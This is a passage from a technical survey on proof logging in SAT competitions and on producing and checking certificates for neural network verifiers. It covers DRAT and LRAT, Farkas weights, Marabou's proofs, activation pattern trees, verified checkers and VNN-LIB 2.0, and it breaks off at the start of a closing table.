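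Writing the proofs slowed solvers very little. The 2018 competition used the same problems in its main track, which required proofs, and its No-Limits track, which did not. Five solver names appeared in the top fifteen of both tracks. Each score below is the total seconds spent on solved problems plus 10,000 for each unsolved one, so lower is better.

| Solver | Main track | No-Limits track | Change without the requirement |
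|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 1,986,048 | 1,958,979 | −1.4% |
| Maple_CM | 1,908,304 | 1,890,452 | −0.9% |
| Maple_CM_ordUIP+ | 1,947,025 | 1,943,354 | −0.2% |
| Maple_CM_Dist | 1,936,290 | 1,943,988 | +0.4% |
| Maple_CM_ordUIP | 1,934,450 | 1,946,595 | +0.6% |

Two of the five solvers did slightly worse without the requirement, so the differences are about as large as the noise. Heule and colleagues conclude from scores like these that proof logging adds very little overhead. This assumes that the entrants switched logging off in the No-Limits track, which the published names don't confirm. But the conclusion is plausible, because a solver has already worked out each learned clause before writing it to disk.

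The checking problem eased with LRAT, a version of DRAT that adds hints. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, developed it because validating DRAT proofs was expensive even for highly optimised checkers. In an LRAT proof, every clause has a number, and each new clause comes with the numbers of the clauses that produce its conflict. If the four clauses of the example are numbers 1 to 4, the LRAT proof is:

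```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line gives clause 5 as $a$ and lists clauses 1 and 2, which produce the conflict. The second gives clause 6 as the empty clause and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4, which produce the conflict in that order. The checker uses only the listed clauses and never has to search.

This is much the same information that the resolution format required in 2013, when entrants found it too hard to supply. With LRAT, solvers could keep writing plain DRAT. DRAT-trim searched for the relevant clauses once, shortened the proof and wrote out the hints, and a simpler, formally verified checker then confirmed the result. This made the final check fast, but the search still took time. The tools in *The GRAT Tool Chain* also turn DRAT into a proof with hints and then check it with verified code. On problems from the 2016 competition, they took less time than DRAT-trim took without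 verified code. Solvers can also write the hints directly. Fazekas and colleagues built this into a format for solvers that answer a series of related queries, and found that it cut checking time substantially.

### Whether the rule made solvers more reliable

SAT solvers were often buggy before the certified tracks began. In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (2010), Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere ran solvers on large numbers of random inputs, a method called fuzzing, and found defects in nearly all the solvers they tested. The defects included crashes, invalid satisfying assignments and wrong verdicts, so this doesn't mean that nearly all the solvers wrongly reported a formula unsatisfiable.

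The best argument for requiring proofs came from the 2013 competition. BreakIDGlucose won a track for hard combinatorial problems that mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and did not require proofs. It was later found that a bug in the code that read the input had made the solver return unsat immediately on eight hard problems. As Heule and colleagues note, none of its answers in the competition was wrong, but the solver hadn't shown that the eight formulas were unsatisfiable, and once its developers fixed the bug it could no longer solve them. No counterexample could have exposed the error, because none existed, and testing the solver on those eight problems with known answers would also have missed it. If the track had required proofs, the solver would not have received points for them.

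In 2018 the rule denied points to gluHack, a small modification of an established solver. DRAT-trim rejected 60 of its proofs, so it got credit for 116 problems instead of the 176 it would have had if the organisers had accepted its answers without checking the proofs. Nobody showed that the 60 answers were false. The solver may have been right but logged its reasoning badly, or it may have had a bug like the one in BreakIDGlucose. The ranking didn't depend on which it was, so the organisers didn't have to find out.

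Heule and colleagues suggest that the rule also improved the solvers, because developers who must submit proofs will run a checker while they write the code. They point to the 2018 parallel track, for solvers that use many processor cores, where entrants didn't have to write proofs. Two versions of the TopoSAT solver had the best scores there until the organisers disqualified them for returning unsat on satisfiable formulas. No solver in the main track made this error.

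This comparison is suggestive, but parallel solvers are also harder to write. Their threads exchange learned clauses while running, which creates bugs that a sequential solver can't have. The 2020 results make the contrast less clear. Excluding entries that went straight to the No-Limits track, ten of 56 main-track entries (18%) failed, four with invalid proofs and six with assignments that didn't satisfy the formula. In the parallel track, the organisers disqualified three of 14 (21%) for wrong answers. These numbers are small, and the kinds of error differ. Main-track solvers still had bugs four years after the rule took effect, though the six bad assignments were for satisfiable problems, which the proof rule doesn't cover.

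The rule certainly stopped unsupported unsat answers from earning points in the main track. It plausibly made solvers more reliable too, but testing that would require running the same fuzzing experiment on solvers from before and after the rule. RUP, rather than the rule, made proofs easy to write. It had done so before 2013, when entrants could have submitted resolution proofs but all chose formats based on RUP. If the organisers had required proofs from everyone in 2005, only one solver would have scored on unsatisfiable problems.

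An accepted file was not always a valid proof by the published standard, either. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, found that a large share of the proofs from a recent competition did not respect the definition of DRAT. The usual cause was the deletion of unit clauses, which are clauses with a single literal. Once a solver knows that $a$ is true, it may discard the clause $a$ as no longer needed, because it remembers the value elsewhere, and log the deletion:

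```
1 0
d 1 0
0
```

Under a strict reading, this proof fails because the deletion leaves only the four original clauses. Each has two literals, so unit propagation cannot start. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* that DRAT checkers typically ignore such deletions, and that they also silently add missing unit clauses.

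This leniency doesn't let false unsat results through. A checker that skips the deletion verifies the proof without that line, and every step of that proof is valid. But it causes problems for anyone else who uses the files, since a program that follows the definition exactly will reject proofs that the competition accepted. In practice, the standard was whatever DRAT-trim accepted. A competition for neural network verifiers would face the same risk if its checker didn't match its published format.

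### The rules in 2026

SAT Competition's 2026 *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* still requires proofs only in the main track. In 2018 the organisers decided against extending the rule to parallel solvers because proof logging is more complicated for them and might slow their progress, and in 2020 they knew of no efficient way to do it. That may be changing, as SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announced in July 2026 a paper by Tan, Schreiber and colleagues on the first formally verified program that checks the reasoning of solvers spread over many machines while they run.

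In the main track, the organisers now disqualify a solver if the checker finds a proof incorrect, just as they would for a wrong answer. They therefore penalise a bug in proof logging as heavily as a false unsat, which the 2013 rules explicitly avoided doing.

Entrants can choose the checker. According to SAT Competition's *Output Format*, the options are DPR, GRAT and VeriPB, each with a formally verified program behind it. GRAT takes DRAT proofs, and DPR takes a generalisation of DRAT with a more powerful rule for adding clauses. VeriPB, which the competition had also supported in 2023, works with linear inequalities instead of clauses. It treats true as 1 and false as 0, so the clause $(a \lor \lnot b)$ becomes $a + (1-b) \ge 1$. In the example, adding this to $a + b \ge 1$ cancels $b$ and gives

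$$2a + 1 \ge 2$$

Since $a$ is either 0 or 1, it must be 1. Solvers that count true variables or exploit symmetries can log their reasoning much more naturally in this form. Neural network verifiers also reason with linear inequalities, although over real numbers.

Anders and colleagues see no reason to switch from DRAT to VeriPB for a solver whose reasoning is easy to express in DRAT, even though converting the proofs takes only simple syntax changes. VeriPB is also stricter, because it carries out deletions of unit clauses as written and does not repair proofs that omit unit clauses. A developer who chooses it could therefore be disqualified for an error that a DRAT checker would have accepted.

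## What a neural network certificate contains and how it is checked

Neural network verifiers reason about real numbers with linear inequalities, so their certificates differ from SAT proofs, which are lists of clauses. A branch-and-bound verifier's certificate is a tree that follows the search. Each internal node records a case split, usually on the state of one ReLU neuron, and each leaf is a case that the verifier proved without splitting further.

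The constraints at a leaf come from the network's equations, the limits on the input, the description of a violation and the splits on the path down from the root. If no split has settled whether a neuron is active, the constraints include the straight lines that bound its ReLU. All the constraints are linear, and the leaf must contain a proof that no values satisfy them all. If every leaf has such a proof and the leaves cover every case, there is no counterexample.

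### Farkas' lemma

A result in linear algebra, Farkas' lemma, provides short evidence that linear constraints contradict each other. Write the constraints as $Av \le b$, where $v$ lists the unknown values and each row of $A$ holds one constraint. Exactly one of two things is true. Either some $v$ satisfies every constraint, or there is a list of weights $y$, one per constraint, with

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^\top A = 0, \qquad y^\top b < 0$$

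The checker multiplies each inequality by its weight and adds the results. The unknowns cancel, leaving zero on the left and a negative number on the right. Zero cannot be at most a negative number, so the inequalities cannot all hold.

Finding the weights may take an optimisation solver, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a few comparisons. The lemma also guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the constraints at a leaf are contradictory.

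### A worked example

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two neurons, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The claim is that $h$ and $k$ are never both at least 0.3. This is true because at least one of them is always zero.

Without a split, the verifier has only the straight lines above each ReLU, $h \le (x+1)/2$ and $k \le (1-x)/2$. With the two conditions for a violation, the constraints are:

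$$
\begin{aligned}
h - \tfrac{1}{2}x &\le 0.5\\
k + \tfrac{1}{2}x &\le 0.5\\
-h &\le -0.3\\
-k &\le -0.3
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding them with weight 1 each gives $0 \le 0.4$, which is true and so proves nothing. No other weights would help, because the point $x = 0$, $h = k = 0.5$ satisfies all four constraints and the lines that bound each ReLU from below. If the claim had been that $h$ and $k$ are never both at least 0.6, the same weights would have given the contradiction $0 \le -0.2$, and the certificate would have needed no split.

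For 0.3, the verifier splits at $x = 0$. When $x \le 0$, the first neuron is inactive, so $h \le 0$. When $x \ge 0$, the second neuron is inactive, so $k \le 0$. Each case contradicts one half of the violation:

```
split at x = 0
  case x <= 0:   h <= 0   and  -h <= -0.3    weights 1, 1
  case x >= 0:   k <= 0   and  -k <= -0.3    weights 1, 1
```

The checker confirms that the constraints match the network and the claim, and that the two cases cover the whole range of $x$. At the first leaf it adds $h \le 0$ and $-h \le -0.3$ and gets $0 \le -0.3$, a contradiction. The second leaf works the same way with $k$, so the checker accepts the certificate.

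Without the last line, the remaining leaf is still correct and its weights still produce a contradiction, but the checker has to reject the certificate because the split has only one case and nothing covers positive $x$. For example, the claim that $h$ alone never reaches 0.3 fails at $x = 1$, but the case $x \le 0$ has a valid leaf with weights 1 and 1. A checker that tested only the leaves in the file would accept a certificate containing just that leaf as proof of the false claim.

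### Learned bounds

The second leaf used $k \le 0$, which doesn't follow from $x \ge 0$ and the original lines, because those lines still allow a violation at $x = h = 0.3$ and $k = 0.35$. The bound comes from the ReLU itself. If $x \ge 0$, the second neuron's input, $-x$, is at most zero, so its output is zero.

Verifiers routinely narrow the ranges of neurons in this way, and a certificate must justify each such step it relies on with a bound lemma. The lemma consists of a bound that the checker can confirm with weights (here $-x \le 0$), a rule about ReLUs, and the new bound that the rule produces ($k \le 0$). Rules can also work backwards from a ReLU's output to its input. If the output is at most 5, so is the input, because the output is never smaller than the input. The checker rejects any lemma that uses a rule outside its fixed list.

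A lemma holds only in the part of the tree where the verifier derived it. If the certificate placed $k \le 0$ at the root, the checker would reject it because $-x$ can be as large as 1 there. The lemma would also be false at the root, since $k = 1$ when $x = -1$.

The verifier could have avoided the lemma by splitting on the second neuron as well. The case $x \ge 0$ would then have two leaves, one with $k = 0$ and one with $k = -x$, and both contradict $k \ge 0.3$. On a large network, replacing lemmas with splits could make the tree enormous.

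Lemmas also take up space, and many are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes the unnecessary ones by working backwards from each leaf. The weights at a leaf show which bounds the contradiction uses. The program keeps the lemmas that supplied those bounds, along with any lemmas they depend on, and drops the rest. It does this as soon as the verifier closes a leaf, so unused lemmas don't pile up in memory.

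### Marabou's proofs

The first of the two main published systems is part of Marabou, a neural network verifier. Isac and colleagues added it in 2022, when they knew of no other neural network verifier that could produce proofs. Marabou is based on Simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and represents the network as equations with a lower and an upper bound for every variable.

This requires a slightly different version of Farkas' lemma, in which a leaf stores one weight per equation. The checker multiplies the equations by their weights and adds them to get a single equation whose right-hand side is zero. It then computes the largest value the left-hand side could take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If that value is below zero, the equation can't hold.

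In an example from the paper, $x_1$ lies between 2 and 3, $x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, and a neuron's input is $b = x_1 - x_2$. The leaf covers the case in which the neuron is inactive, so $b \le 0$. Its single nonzero weight, −1, turns the equation $x_1 - x_2 - b = 0$ into

$$-x_1 + x_2 + b = 0$$

The left-hand side is at most $-2 + 1 + 0 = -1$, so this case is impossible.

If a variable's lower bound is already above its upper bound, the leaf just names the variable, as both leaves of the worked example do. After the split, $h$ must be at least 0.3 and at most 0, and after the lemma the same is true of $k$.

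Any weighted sum of true equations is true, so slightly inaccurate weights can't lead to a false conclusion if the checker adds correctly. Inequalities are less practical because the unknowns have to cancel exactly, which rounded weights rarely achieve.

Simplex can tighten thousands of bounds in one run, and storing a justification for each would take too much memory. For each variable, Marabou keeps one list of weights for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. Each list gives the weights needed to derive its bound directly from the limits that held when the verifier reached the current node. When Marabou finds a tighter bound, it updates the list and doesn't store the intermediate steps.

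The checker first compares the root with the problem it was given. It then goes through the tree branch by branch, updating the equations and bounds. At each split it confirms that the children are the two states of a ReLU in the network, which would catch the missing leaf. It also checks each lemma against the permitted rules and each leaf against its weights.

Isac and colleagues ran the system on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and Marabou returned unsat on 113. The checker could not confirm 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in those proofs, probably because of rounding in Marabou. It passed these 77 leaves, spread over 16 proofs, to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. cvc5 found that all of them were contradictory, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of the reasons it recorded were wrong.

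The proofs did not cover everything Marabou normally does. Isac and colleagues switched off many of its bound-propagation components because they had not yet added logging to them. Marabou also simplified each problem before logging began, and the proofs didn't justify that step.

### Activation pattern trees

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer took nearly the opposite approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025). Their certificates, called activation pattern tree proofs, record the splits and leave out the weights and the lemmas. Verifiers compute bounds in very different ways, but α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and several others all split on the state of neurons. According to the paper, a format that records only these splits can serve all of them. The researchers adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to write proofs in this format.

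For the worked example, after a few lines that declare the variables and state the limits on $x$, $h$ and $k$, the proof itself would be:

```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0))))
```

`N_1` is the input of the first neuron, and each `and` line is a leaf. The file doesn't include the network's weights, because the checker reads them from the same ONNX file that the verifier reads.

The file is a flat list of leaves, so the checker has to confirm that they form a complete tree, with both states present at every split. In the paper's example, a network has four neurons and therefore 16 activation patterns. The proof's four leaves fix one, two, three and three neurons, so they cover 8, 4, 2 and 2 patterns, which add up to 16. If one leaf were missing, the total would fall short, and the checker would stop with an error before examining the others.

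At each leaf, the checker rebuilds the constraints from the network and asks Gurobi whether anything satisfies them. It does not rely on straight lines for the neurons that the path leaves undecided. Instead, it describes each one exactly, with a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1. For the second neuron in the worked example, the constraints are:

$$k \ge 0, \qquad k \ge -x, \qquad k \le a, \qquad k \le -x + 1 - a$$

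With $a = 0$, this gives $k \le 0$. With $a = 1$, it gives $k \le -x$, which is also at most zero because $x \ge 0$ at this leaf. Both contradict $k \ge 0.3$, so Gurobi can close the leaf without a lemma. But it has to use the fact that $a$ is a whole number, because $a = 0.35$ would again allow $x = 0.3$ and $k = 0.35$.

So this checker has to do some searching, which a checker of Farkas weights never does. It has more to search when the verifier has split less. In the experiments, the median problem the checker had to solve still had 179 undecided neurons when the proof came from α,β-CROWN, and 545 when it came from NeuralSAT, which produces smaller trees. A tree with no splits is a valid certificate for any true property, but Gurobi then has to verify the network from scratch. This will happen whenever a verifier settles an instance by bound propagation alone.

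The checker can also shorten the proof. After it closes a leaf, it tries the parent node, and if Gurobi can close that too, the checker skips the leaf's sibling. The tree is therefore more a guide to where the problem becomes easy than a full record of the proof.

Marabou has to log a reason for every step, which means changing the verifier in many places, and every new technique needs a rule in the checker. A developer can add activation pattern trees by recording only the splits, but the checker then has to repeat much of the verifier's work, using a commercial solver that users have to trust.

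A Farkas check tests the verifier's reasoning, so it fails if the verifier closes a leaf for a bad reason, even if the leaf really is contradictory. The activation pattern checker accepts such a leaf because it derives the contradiction itself. Accepting is harmless if the only question is whether the property holds, but a developer looking for bugs in the verifier would learn more from the Farkas check.

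### Exact fractions

Marabou's checker and Gurobi both compute with rounded numbers. Even the 0.3 in the worked example has no exact binary form, so a computer stores a number very slightly below it. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, December 2025) proposes avoiding this rounding by writing certificates as exact fractions, and defines two kinds of certificate.

An infeasibility certificate is a list of Farkas weights for a leaf, as in the worked example. An entailment certificate proves that a new inequality, $c^\top v \le \tau$, follows from the existing ones. It needs weights with

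$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^\top A = c^\top, \qquad y^\top b \le \tau$$

In one of his examples, $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and a neuron's input is $s = -2x - 1/5$. Adding twice the inequality $-x \le 0$ to $s + 2x \le -1/5$ gives $s \le -1/5$, so the neuron is always inactive. The checker can confirm the arithmetic of this bound lemma without rounding. The verifier can still use rounded arithmetic in its search, as long as the certificate it exports is exact.

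Gokavarapu also proves that if a leaf has $d$ variables, some valid certificate uses at most $d + 1$ of its inequalities, however many the verifier generated. The certificate for the 0.6 claim reaches this limit, with weights on four inequalities in three variables. The limit is less useful for a real network because every neuron adds variables.

The proofs show that exact weights exist, but not how much work it takes to recover them from a solver's rounded output. Converting each rounded weight into a fraction will usually leave small remainders where the unknowns should cancel. One would have to solve the underlying equations again in exact arithmetic, and Gokavarapu reports no experiments on how long that takes.

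In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), he outlines a verifier that would produce these certificates, and proves that a certificate establishes the property for the whole input range if its leaves together cover that range. A split can divide an input's range or fix a neuron's state. He also gives a rule for merging lemmas. For example, if the output is at most 0 in one half of the range and at most 1 in the other, the certificate can record that it is at most 1 throughout. He released no software, and the examples in both papers are small enough to check by hand.

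### Proofs about a smaller network

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* addresses verifiers that replace a network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse, a step that existing proof systems can't record. Its method uses two proofs. One shows that the smaller network has the property, and the other shows that every output of the original network is also a possible output of the smaller one, so the property carries over to the original.

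The smaller network comes from CORA, which merges neurons with similar ranges. Suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and another's between 0.15 and 0.2, and they feed into a third neuron with weights 1 and 2. Their combined contribution lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so CORA can delete both neurons and add "some number from 0.4 to 0.6" to the third neuron's input. The new network is less precise, but its possible outputs include all those of the original. The second proof must show that the merged neurons' ranges are correct, because a wrong range could make the smaller network leave out a real violation.

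Merging too many neurons can create counterexamples that the original network doesn't have. In that case, the method restores some detail and tries again. It produces proofs only after the verifier returns unsat on the smaller network, to avoid logging failed attempts. The researchers use Marabou to verify the smaller network, but they first convert it into a form Marabou accepts, because an ordinary network can't contain a value given as a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. They describe this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later.

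### What the certificates cover

| Approach | What the certificate records | What the checker does at a leaf | Networks covered | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's proofs | Splits, lemmas and Farkas weights | Combines the equations and compares bounds | ReLU | 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each |
| Activation pattern trees | Splits | Rebuilds the constraints and solves them with Gurobi | ReLU, with fully connected or convolutional layers | 16 networks with 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters |
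| Exact fractions | Splits, lemmas and weights as fractions | Adds up inequalities exactly | ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions | Worked examples with up to two ReLUs |
| Abstraction | A proof for the smaller network and a proof that it covers the original | Depends on the proof system for the smaller network | Layered networks that CORA can merge and Marabou can verify | None yet |

Marabou's method should extend to other functions made of straight pieces, such as max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. Each piece would become a branch of a split. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no straight pieces to split into, and Isac and colleagues left them for future work.

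The activation pattern checker doesn't support residual networks, in which a layer's input is added to its output. Its developers call this a straightforward engineering limitation. They also left the ACAS Xu networks out of their evaluation, because verifiers can decide those networks' properties without splitting on neurons, so the two groups' evaluations have no networks in common.

Marabou's proofs and the exact-fraction certificates require the violation to be described by linear constraints that must all hold together. Local robustness doesn't quite fit that form, because the frog picture has nine rival classes and a violation occurs if any one of them scores at least as high as the frog class. The certificate therefore has to rule out nine separate violations, either in nine trees or in one tree that first splits by class.

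None of these certificates records the bound propagation with optimised slopes that the strongest verifiers run on a graphics processor. In principle, the slopes would be good evidence. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so a checker that had the final slopes could repeat one pass of the calculation without knowing how the verifier chose them. One difficulty is the number of slopes. α,β-CROWN adjusts them separately for each case, and it can use different slopes for each neuron's range and for the final margin, so the number per leaf can grow with the square of the number of neurons. Copying the slopes of every case to disk would also slow down the step that makes α,β-CROWN fast. Rounding is another difficulty, because a leaf that closes by a tiny margin in 32-bit arithmetic may not close when the checker repeats the calculation more precisely. So far, developers have either switched off the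 techniques they couldn't log, as Isac and colleagues did, or left the bounds out of the certificate, as in activation pattern trees. The second choice lets α,β-CROWN run at nearly full strength, but Gurobi then has to close each leaf without the slopes that made it easy.

Transformers are harder still to certify because they multiply variables together and use softmax, a smooth function, and none of the four approaches handles either operation. So no tool could yet write one of these certificates for the vision transformers on which Marabou returned false unsat answers in 2024.

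## The checker and what must still be trusted

Trusting an accepted certificate means trusting the checker and the steps that come before it. One program exports the network to an ONNX file, and another turns that file and the specification into constraints. The checker then does its arithmetic as compiled code on a physical processor. A mistake at any of these steps can lead the checker to accept a certificate for a false claim.

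### From the network file to the constraints

In the worked example of the previous section, the neurons $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are never both at least 0.3. Suppose the ONNX file instead holds a network in which both neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The claim is false for this network, since $x = 1$ makes both outputs 1. But if the program that reads the file mistakenly negates the second weight, it produces the same constraints as the worked example, and the two-leaf certificate is valid for those constraints.

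Whether the checker detects the error depends on where it gets its constraints. The activation pattern checker builds them from the ONNX file. If it reads the file correctly, it finds that $h = k = 1$ is possible when $x \ge 0$ and rejects the certificate. It would miss the error if it loaded the file with the same faulty library as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) reports that a Marabou certificate carries its own copy of the constraints. A checker that starts from this copy accepts the false claim.

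The specification can go wrong in the same way. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 1.0 had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The specification also has to describe what the user cares about. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a network that controls a car's braking from its distance to the car ahead and their relative speed. Training rescales both inputs to between −1 and 1, so somebody has to convert the safety rule to the same scale. A certificate for a wrongly converted rule is still valid, and no checker can detect the error.

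### Rounding in the checker

Isac and colleagues wrote the first checker for Marabou's certificates in C++ with floating-point numbers. Like Marabou, it could skip a leaf because of a programming error or check one incorrectly because of rounding.

At a leaf, the checker adds up many terms and accepts if the total is below zero. Double precision rounds $10^{17} - 1$ as well as $10^{17} + 1$ to $10^{17}$, which is enough to turn the verdict around:

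| Terms at the leaf | Exact total | Ordinary rounding | Always rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10^{17} + 1) - 10^{17} - 0.5$ | 0.5, reject | −0.5, accept | 15.5, reject |
| $(10^{17} - 1) - 10^{17} + 0.5$ | −0.5, accept | 0.5, reject | 0.5, reject |

With ordinary rounding, the checker can accept a leaf that proves nothing and reject one that is a valid proof. Real certificates contain much smaller numbers, so rounding matters only when the total is very close to zero. This is still a risk if the person submitting the certificate wants a false claim to pass, because researchers have already built networks that exploit such borderline cases in verifiers.

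A checker can avoid false acceptances with little extra computation by rounding up at every step. Its total is then never too low, so a negative total is always a proof. But the total may be too high, so the checker rejects more valid certificates, as in the table's second row. Exact arithmetic gives the correct result in both rows.

### The Imandra checker

Desmartin, Isac and their co-authors rewrote the Marabou checker in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. This let them prove theorems about the code they run, without a separate mathematical model of it. Imandra computes with exact numbers of any length.

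The Marabou example from the previous section shows how the checker treats a leaf. There, $x_1$ is at least 2, $x_2$ is at most 1, $b$ is at most 0, and Marabou's weight gives the equation $-x_1 + x_2 + b = 0$. The checker writes each bound as an expression that cannot be negative and adds them all to the left-hand side of the equation:

$$(-x_1 + x_2 + b) + (x_1 - 2) + (1 - x_2) + (-b) = -1$$

If some values satisfied every constraint, the first bracket would be zero and the others at least zero, so the total could not be −1. Every variable has a lower and an upper bound, so the checker can always cancel any variable terms left over from the weighted equations. Rounding in Marabou's weights therefore doesn't invalidate the proof unless the error is large enough to raise the total to zero.

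The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at its root. The proof works up from the leaves, where the argument above applies. At each split, Desmartin and colleagues proved that any values satisfying the parent's constraints also satisfy those of at least one child, so if both children are impossible, the parent is too. The checker can't represent a certificate with a missing case, because its data type for trees gives every split exactly two subtrees. An earlier version of the work, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), verified the leaf check and several facts about splits, but not the whole algorithm.

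The researchers tested the checker on 456 certificates for two small networks, with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons. It accepted all of them, as did the C++ checker, which was considerably faster. The test therefore gives no evidence that the C++ checker makes mistakes in practice. However, it was an easy test because the researchers left out every certificate of 5 megabytes or more.

The theorem starts from the constraints in Marabou's certificate, so the checker wouldn't catch the stray minus sign. Those constraints include a range for every hidden neuron, which Marabou computes by passing the input ranges forward through the network. The checker takes these ranges as given. If Marabou rounded one inwards, the constraints would leave out some of the network's real behaviour, and a proof that they have no solution could miss a violation. The researchers plan to extend the guarantee to specifications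 written in Vehicle, a higher-level language for stating properties of networks.

Another gap is that the researchers have not proved the checker's code for bound lemmas correct, and they switched lemmas off for the test. They call lemmas key to verifying larger networks, so the theorem currently covers only certificates without lemmas, which are the least practical at scale.

The last gap is the software the checker depends on. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* describes translating the Imandra code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and compiling it with a standard compiler. The implementation of exact numbers comes from an existing OCaml library. Users have to trust the translation, the compiler and the library, as well as Imandra itself.

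### Verified checkers for SAT proofs

SAT researchers have closed most of these gaps. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced LRAT along with verified checkers for it in Coq and ACL2, two proof assistants. As with Imandra, the proofs cover the checking algorithm, but users still rely on an ordinary compiler to run it.

CakePB, the verified program behind VeriPB, goes further. VeriPB first translates a solver's proof into a stricter, more detailed format, and CakePB checks the result. Nobody needs to trust VeriPB, because CakePB accepts the translated proof only if it is valid. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about CakePB's machine code, the instructions that the processor runs. According to the theorem, if the program prints its success message, the file that the user named contains a formula that no assignment satisfies. The theorem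 covers reading the file, checking the proof and compiling the program. If CakePB runs out of memory, it reports an error instead of printing the success message.

The theorem assumes that the operating system loads the program correctly and that the files and processor behave as their mathematical model describes. Users also have to trust HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the theorem. According to Anders and colleagues, an earlier verified checker for SAT proofs has an essentially identical theorem and uses the same definitions of the file format and of satisfiability.

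Such a theorem is possible partly because a SAT problem is self-contained. The file is a list of clauses, and a few definitions are enough to define its meaning. A neural network problem also depends on a second file, the network, which may combine dozens of kinds of operation. An equivalent theorem would need a mathematical definition of each operation.

### What the network and the property mean

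Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) argue in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0's lack of a formal semantics holds back certificates. A formal semantics gives every valid file one precise mathematical meaning. Without it, a verifier and a checker can derive different questions from the same file, and the checker may then accept a proof of something the user never asked about.

Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and a semantics. Apart from a line with the version number, the worked example would look like this:

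```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= Y[0] 0.3) (>= Y[1] 0.3)))
```

Under the semantics, this asks whether some input makes both assertions true. Unsat means that none does.

Writing `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as an exact mathematical function, even though the answer may then be wrong for the network that runs. Writing `float32` would make the question about the network as a computer runs it, with 32-bit numbers and rounding at every step. Version 1.0 had no way to mark this difference. Roy and colleagues included the `real` option because many existing verifiers work that way and they did not want to exclude them all. All four certificate formats in the previous section prove statements about exact numbers, so they can settle a `real` query but not a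 `float32` one.

VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the meaning of ONNX files undefined because ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. The standard lists what any network format has to supply, including its number types and the function that each network computes. Roy and colleagues call this list a network theory. Each version of ONNX could have its own network theory without changes to the rest of the standard. Roy and colleagues also formalised the standard in Agda, another proof assistant, which shows that its definitions fit together. The formalisation can't show that a checker interprets an ONNX convolution correctly until somebody writes the network theory for ONNX. A working group has been developing a semantics for a safety-related subset of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

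The query above also doesn't name a network file. The user supplies the file when running the verifier, so that people can re-export a network without rewriting its specification. A certificate that carries its own constraints should therefore include a cryptographic fingerprint of the ONNX file and the specification, or somebody could present it with the wrong network.

Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. Every benchmark on the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version 2.0 specification, although some tools fell back on version 1.0 for input they could not parse. Ladner and colleagues aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

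### Checking exported bounds in TorchLean

TorchLean supplies the missing semantics by defining the network inside the proof assistant Lean. It represents a network as a graph of operations, each with a mathematical definition, and uses the same graph to run the network and to check claims about it.

For α,β-CROWN, the certificate contains the range of each neuron's input, the linear bounds, the neuron states the verifier fixed by splitting, and the optimised slopes that other formats leave out. Lean repeats the calculation one operation at a time and accepts the certificate only if the exported bounds agree with its own. George and colleagues intend each such checker to come with a theorem that the property holds for the graph whenever the checker accepts.

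Their experiments don't yet provide that guarantee end to end. For problems in the VNN-COMP format, a Python script converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a form that Lean can read. Lean recomputes the bounds using the processor's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which its proof kernel cannot reason about. The result therefore depends on the script and on rounding. On 30 problems with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, Lean's own bounds proved six properties, while an external α-CROWN program proved 13. George and colleagues don't count the external results as trusted until Lean has checked the exported bounds.

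TorchLean also includes a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, and interval arithmetic that its developers have proved sound for that model. A checker could use these to prove statements about rounded computation instead of exact numbers. The proofs would still assume that the model matches a real processor or GPU, as the developers acknowledge.

### What each kind of check leaves to trust

The table shows what has to be correct before somebody can rely on an unsat answer. The verified checker is the one in Imandra.

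| Step | No certificate | Ordinary checker | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to ONNX | Export tool | Export tool | Export tool |
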